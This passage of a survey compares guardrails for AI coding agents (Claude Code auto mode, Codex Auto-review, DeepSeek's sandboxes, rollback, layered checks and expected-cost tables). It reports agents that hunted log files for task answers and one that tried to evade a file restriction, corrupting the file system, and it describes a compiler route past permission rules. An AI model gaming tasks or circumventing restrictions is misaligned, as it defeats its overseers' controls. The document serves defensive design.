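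In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode without Anthropic's involvement. They argue that the text of a command can reveal too little about what it will do. For example, `make clean` normally deletes files that a project can rebuild, but a badly written project file could make it delete the source code.

Wu and colleagues' alternative, Caper, checkpoints the container and runs the command inside it with the network off. A model then reads a short report of what the command did and either keeps the result or restores the checkpoint. They compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode.

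| Tasks that ended in harm | Six existing systems | Caper |
|---|---|---|
| SABER, a set of risky coding tasks | 14.8–21.2% | 6.7% |
| Tasks in which a tool had hidden harmful effects | 35.3–94.1% | 7.8% |

Caper wrongly blocked only 1 of 102 harmless versions of the tasks with hidden effects. However, Wu and colleagues built those tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses. They also ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's, so the results are better evidence about judging commands by their text than about Anthropic's product. Like other systems that rely on rollback, Caper can't safely test a command's effects on an outside service.

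### Work for the user and the company

Auto mode works without configuration, but by default its classifier treats only the current project folder and the online repositories connected to it as trusted. It may therefore block a routine upload to a company's own storage. The company can prevent this by describing its trusted systems in plain English, and Anthropic provides a command that drafts the description. Writing this description takes less work than listing every permitted command.

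A careless change to the settings can also remove protection. If a user writes a new list of block rules and leaves out the marker that includes Anthropic's defaults, the new list replaces the defaults. One developer's exception can override some of the company's block rules. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends ordinary deny rules, which Claude Code enforces before it runs the classifier.

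Each call to the classifier adds a delay and uses tokens. In August, Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for these tokens, but it has published no figures for the delay. Users may still save time overall, since *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Vorwerck's article, published by Anthropic, describes how three companies use auto mode. At Gusto, which makes business software, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a blocked action. The classifier therefore intervenes fairly often, but this figure doesn't measure how often it is right. One Gusto engineer still approves each action by hand when working on live servers. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, engineers use fixed rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete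 whole folders. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

Users can combine auto mode with the sandbox. When a sandboxed command needs the internet, Claude lists the sites, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. If the classifier approves, the sandbox opens those sites for that command alone. The user no longer has to predict which sites a job will need, and the operating system still blocks all the others. Anthropic says a sandbox still adds protection in unattended runs because the classifier judges individual actions and doesn't isolate the agent. But the sandbox is off by default, so many users of auto mode probably don't have this protection.

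### OpenAI's Codex starts with the sandbox

Codex uses similar guardrails but relies more on the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the sandbox is on by default, commands have no network access, and they can normally write only to the project and temporary folders. Codex also makes a project's Git history read-only, so a faulty cleanup script can't erase it. Codex runs most commands within these limits without asking and requests approval when it needs to go beyond them.

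By default, the user answers these requests. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends them to a separate agent instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found another way to proceed in four cases and asked the user in the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

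| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off by default | On by default |
| Actions the model reviews | Most shell commands and outside requests | Requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits |
| Tool results shown to the reviewer | Not in Claude Code's own classifier requests | Yes, where relevant |
| Repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
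| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The miss rates in the last row are not comparable because synthetic cases can be easier to recognise. Anthropic's classifier missed far fewer synthetic leaks than real cases of overreach.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, and can look up missing information. The reviewer can therefore check where a job number came from, which Claude Code's classifier often can't. It also reads material that may contain planted instructions, but in OpenAI's tests it refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection attempts involving leaks or malicious code.

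The reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. If all those requests were harmless, its false positive rate was 0.9%. But users sometimes approve harmful requests, so some of its refusals may have been correct.

Codex's approach needs fewer model reviews, but nobody reviews what the agent does inside the sandbox, where it could still delete unsaved work in the project folder. Claude Code's classifier reviews most shell commands wherever they act, but if it wrongly approves a command while the sandbox is off, that command runs with the user's full access.

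OpenAI advises users who see too many requests to adjust the sandbox before loosening the reviewer's rules, for example by giving Codex access to one extra folder or allowing a specific test command. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had instead allowed every command beginning with `python`, a shortcut that Claude Code's users also often took.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products' resistance to prompt injection. The company ran 72 attacks ten times against each model, using versions of the products available in July 2026.

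| Attacks that succeeded | No permission checks | With the reviewing model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude Code had the better result, but Anthropic exaggerates when it says the test illustrates the power of auto mode. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without it, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. OpenAI's Auto-review made a much larger difference, reducing successful attacks by about 70%. The test also left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

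## Choosing a combination for a given job

Claude Code and Codex combine their guardrails for one kind of job, a coding agent working for a single developer. DeepSeek has to run many kinds of job at once. It trains its agents on tasks that range from short scripts to operating an Android phone. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that runs these tasks. The platform, which DeepSeek made public in September, offers four kinds of sandbox because no single kind can run all the tasks efficiently.

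### Four kinds of sandbox at DeepSeek

| Sandbox | Typical tasks | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable container | Short scripts, compiling code | Traces of one task may remain for the next |
| Ordinary container | Software engineering, general tool use | Shares a kernel with other containers |
| MicroVM | Security exercises, operating a computer by its screen | Uses more memory and starts more slowly |
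| Full virtual machine | Android, programs with heavy graphics | Uses the most resources |

DSec starts the reusable containers in advance, so short scripts have no container startup delay. It cleans up after each task but does not guarantee that it removes everything. Whoever submits the task chooses the sandbox.

Ordinary containers and microVMs make up most of the sandboxes and use most of the computing resources. Huang and colleagues give no exact shares, but a one-week sample of image use covered more than 1.5 million containers and 390,000 microVMs. One server has run 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs at once. A server can run this many because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model, and about 90% of sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request.

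Published measurements show that preparing a sandbox and sharing a server with other work can cause more delay than the sandbox itself. In a test with 8,192 containers, all the tasks finished in about 35 minutes when each container fetched only the files it needed, and in over 60 minutes when it first downloaded its whole image. A chess-playing agent took 45.2% longer per move when other work used half the server. DeepSeek reduced this slowdown to 17.3% by changing how the sandboxes share the processor. The measurements do not compare the start-up times of the four sandboxes.

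DeepSeek also runs its containers inside virtual machines, so code that breaks out of a container still has to get past the virtual machine. This second boundary matters even without an attacker. One agent crashed the kernel when an ordinary text search over every file on the system triggered a kernel bug.

Other agents looked for the answers to their tasks in DSec's log files. After DeepSeek restricted access to files, one agent tried to get around the restriction with an obscure command that swaps the contents of two files. The attempt corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. A new guardrail can therefore lead an agent to try something more dangerous than what the guardrail blocks.

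### Eleven coding agents compared

Companies that make coding agents disagree about whether to include a sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven agents and found that five had no built-in sandbox. The table shows some of the differences.

| Agent | Built-in sandbox | Other main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Linux, macOS and Windows | Rules and a reviewing model |
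| Gemini CLI | Linux, macOS and Windows | Four approval modes |
| Hermes | Only if the user runs it in a container or on another machine | Blocked commands and scans for planted instructions |
| OpenCode | None | Rules for commands and saved copies of files |
| Mistral Vibe | None | Permission rules and checkpoints |
| Pi | None | Extensions that the user adds |

Some large products have no sandbox of their own, including Hermes and OpenCode, which each have more than half a million lines of code. Pi's developers deliberately left one out, arguing that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That concern is fair, but leaving out the sandbox means that users who never add an extension have no isolation.

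The agents also differ in what they can undo. OpenCode saves the project's files at each step in a hidden Git repository, so a user can return both the files and the conversation to an earlier point. Pi can return to an earlier point in the conversation but leaves the files as they are. A user who switches between the two could easily be wrong about whether going back will restore the files.

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, April 2026), a study of 13 open-source agents, found that most agents built for benchmarks run commands in Docker containers, while agents for everyday use have no common approach. One likely reason is that a benchmark task uses a disposable copy of a project, while a developer wants the agent to work with real files and tools that are already set up. Neither study tested how much harm the different designs prevent, so their findings don't show which is best.

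### How guardrails affect one another

The sandbox determines what a rollback can restore. DeepSeek can save a microVM's memory as well as its disk, so running programs resume when the microVM is restored. Cline, an open-source coding agent, keeps a hidden Git repository that covers only workspace files.

DARS-Agent, a research system that tries several solutions to the same problem, does not save its container at each step. To return to step 20, it resets the container and reruns the first 20 commands. If one of those commands sent a web request, rerunning it would send the request again. An earlier version of DeepSeek's training system avoided this by replaying the recorded results of finished commands instead of rerunning them.

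Rollback reduces the number of actions that need checking. Claude Code skips the classifier for most edits in the project folder because the user can undo them. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formula. For each action, the system estimates how likely it is to be wrong, how bad the result would be and whether anyone could reverse it. It then runs the action, verifies it, tries it in a sandbox or asks a person, whichever has the lowest expected loss.

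In a simulation, 7.0% of runs ended in serious harm under this rule, compared with 15.5% when the system could only verify actions. But the verification-only system also had no sandboxes or human approval, so the difference doesn't show how much knowing what is reversible helps by itself. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that human approval removes 96% of errors, a far higher rate than Anthropic's testers achieved.

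Limiting what an agent can do in advance leaves less to monitor at run time. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a prototype that works on a temporary copy of the project. The model can't write shell commands and can test its work only by calling a function that always runs pytest, so Ark needs no classifier for shell commands. But pytest runs the project's Python files, which the agent may have changed, so the tests should still run in a sandbox.

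A broad allow rule can prevent a later check from running, which is why auto mode suspends a rule that allows every Python command. In OpenCode, the last matching rule applies, so a user who forbids `git push` and then adds a rule allowing every Git command has allowed `git push` again.

Other products prevent this kind of mistake. OpenHands can run several risk checks on an action and use the most severe result. Hermes always blocks a short list of commands, such as one that erases a disk, even when the user has turned off approvals. It skips its usual command checks inside a container, but applies them if the user has shared a folder from the host, because commands could then damage files outside the container.

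Two guardrails can also leave a gap between them. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) concerns a coding agent that has to compile a program without reading part of its source code. Permission rules cover the agent's file tools, and a sandbox covers its shell commands. This works only if every attempt to read the protected files goes through one of the two. The rules have to allow the compiler, which has a mode that prints source code instead of compiling it. An agent could use that mode to read the protected files without breaking the rules.

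### When two checks miss the same action

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, the second check misses 10% of what the first let through, so together they miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same actions, together they still miss 10%.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the formula for the cases in between. With miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses, the share that both checks miss is:

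*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two checks each miss 10% of cases, the share that both miss is 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, compared with 1% for independent checks.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks miss the same harmful actions, using a set of 560. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% were missed by both. This is more than the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% were missed by both the rules and one of the models, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

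Pairing models from different companies helped little. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models make more similar errors as they become more capable, so such pairings may help even less in the future. Fixed rules, by contrast, match patterns in the text of an action and fail for different reasons than a model does.

Independence is not enough if one of the checks is poor. The fixed rules missed 53% on actions involving cloud services, which they did not target. Even if those misses were independent of the model's, the rules would let through about half of what the model missed. In Anthropic's tester study, a more extreme case, 10.4% of the dangerous commands got past both the testers and the classifier. This is close to the 9.5% expected from independent checks, but the testers caught too few commands for their independence to matter much.

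Improving one check does not always improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught no harmful action that all three models in a panel had missed. A developer should therefore test a new check on the harmful actions that the existing checks miss.

Some checks also refer difficult cases to a person. One model missed 1.4% of harmful actions if the person stopped everything it referred, and 9.8% if the person stopped none of it. A company that counts referrals as successes without knowing how carefully people review them could greatly overestimate its protection.

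Yang used a fixed set of actions, with no attacker adapting to the checks, and did not show that rules and models fail independently. The expected 1.4% would offer little reassurance against an attacker who knows both and looks for an action that gets past them.

### Comparing expected costs

A developer can compare combinations by putting their costs and remaining risks into a single sum:

*expected cost = delay + setup + interruptions + chance of harm × loss that cannot be recovered*

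Delay here includes both waiting time and the price of extra computing and model use. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that Codex's reviewing model used about 6,000 input tokens per action it checked, while each check in Claude Code used 30,000 to 180,000. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million input tokens, 100 checks would cost $0.60 in Codex and $3 to $18 in Claude Code.

Interruptions include the time people spend answering requests. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) uses a similar sum to show that giving an agent more autonomy reduces interruptions but increases exposure to its mistakes.

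Sandboxes, checks and rules mainly reduce the chance of harm, while rollback reduces the loss that remains afterwards. The three examples below apply the sum to one month of work. **All their dollar amounts and chances of harm are invented.**

#### Short data analysis for many users

A company runs a million short scripts a month for customers who must not see each other's data. A leak between customers would cost it $1 million. Nobody approves individual scripts, so interruptions cost nothing.

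| Combination | Delay | Setup | Chance × loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused container with no network | $100 | $300 | 1% × $1,000,000 = $10,000 | $10,400 |
| New isolate for each script, with a few chosen functions | $200 | $800 | 0.1% × $1,000,000 = $1,000 | **$2,000** |
| New microVM for each script, with no network | $3,000 | $500 | 0.01% × $1,000,000 = $100 | $3,600 |

Isolates cost least, even though developers have to do extra work to make data analysis packages run in them. But if the company found a way to start microVMs from saved snapshots, and their delay cost fell from $3,000 to $1,000, the total for microVMs would drop to $1,600 and they would become the best choice.

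The reused container would be the better choice only if a leak cost less than about $67,000, which might be true when all the scripts belong to one organisation. That is the case at DeepSeek, which helps explain why it can use reusable containers for short tasks.

#### A coding agent on a laptop

A developer uses a coding agent every day and keeps a copy of the Git history on another computer. The worst likely outcome is losing $1,000 worth of recent work that is not yet in Git. The developer's time is worth $1 a minute.

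| Combination, each with the Git copy | Delay | Setup | Interruptions | Chance × loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | $0 | $5 | $100 | 3% × $1,000 = $30 | $135 |
| Reviewing model | $10 | $5 | $5 | 2% × $1,000 = $20 | **$40** |
| Sandbox, and a reviewing model for requests to go outside it | $5 | $40 | $5 | 0.5% × $1,000 = $5 | $55 |

The reviewing model is the cheapest choice because the sandbox needs 40 minutes of upkeep a month. If the developer's tools needed fewer adjustments and upkeep took 20 minutes, the sandbox combination would cost $35 and become the cheapest. The change would come entirely from ease of development, since the sandbox would be no safer or faster. This fits Prasakis's survey, in which few sandbox users complained about speed.

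#### An agent with access to a production database

An agent maintains the database behind a company's live service. If the agent deletes the data and the company has no usable backup, the company loses $500,000. With a usable backup, the company loses only $20,000 from the interruption.

| Combination | Delay | Setup | Interruptions | Chance × loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing model, with backups the agent can delete | $20 | $50 | $30 | 1% × $500,000 = $5,000 | $5,100 |
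| Reviewing model, with delayed deletion and backups the agent can't delete | $20 | $300 | $30 | 1% × $20,000 = $200 | **$550** |
| The same protected backups, plus a person's approval for every change | $20 | $400 | $600 | 0.1% × $20,000 = $20 | $1,040 |

The benefits of protecting the backups far outweigh the drawbacks. Once they are protected, a deletion is fairly easy to repair, so also requiring a person's approval isn't worthwhile.

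Now suppose the service takes bookings around the clock, so that an interruption costs $200,000 even if the company recovers all its data. PocketOS's customers had this kind of disruption for a weekend. The combination without approval then costs $2,350, and the one with approval costs $1,220. Approval is worthwhile if an interruption costs more than about $74,000.

That result depends on the table's assumption that the reviewer stops nine out of ten harmful changes that would otherwise go ahead. If the reviewer stopped only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the combination with approval would cost about $2,750, and the company would do better without approval.

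A credential that can't delete data would prevent deletions even when the reviewer is tired. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model, which multiplies the chance of a harmful action by its severity and by how widely the harm spreads. In that model, neither reviewing actions nor undoing them afterward can replace removing the agent's ability to cause irreversible harm.

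### What the expected cost leaves out

The sum omits the value of useful work that a guardrail prevents. The guardrails in *AgentGuard* raised the average cost of a run by only 2.5%, but that figure leaves out the harmless work the agent abandoned. A developer could add the value of prevented work to the sum as another cost. This cost would be large for isolates if many customers needed packages that cannot run in them.

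The sum also treats the chance of harm as fixed, although attackers look for weaknesses and agents sometimes work around new restrictions. The chance is also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.1% a month, a company would need about 3,000 months without an incident. Tests with deliberate attacks can find weaknesses much sooner, but they don't show how often someone will exploit those weaknesses.

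The most serious omission from expected cost is whether the company could survive a rare, very large loss. A 0.1% chance of losing $1 million adds $1,000 to the expected cost, the same as a certain loss of $1,000. A company with $200,000 in the bank could pay $1,000 every month but could not survive losing $1 million once. The calculation may also leave out harm to customers, unless the company has to compensate them.

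If a thousand companies use the same isolates, one flaw in the language engine could expose them all in the same week, even though each company's expected loss looks small. Cloudflare or an insurer would have to plan for those simultaneous losses rather than for an average month.

A developer can solve part of this problem by setting a limit before comparing expected costs. For the production database, the limit might be that no single credential can delete both the data and its backups. The developer would reject any combination that breaks the limit, then use expected cost to choose among the rest.
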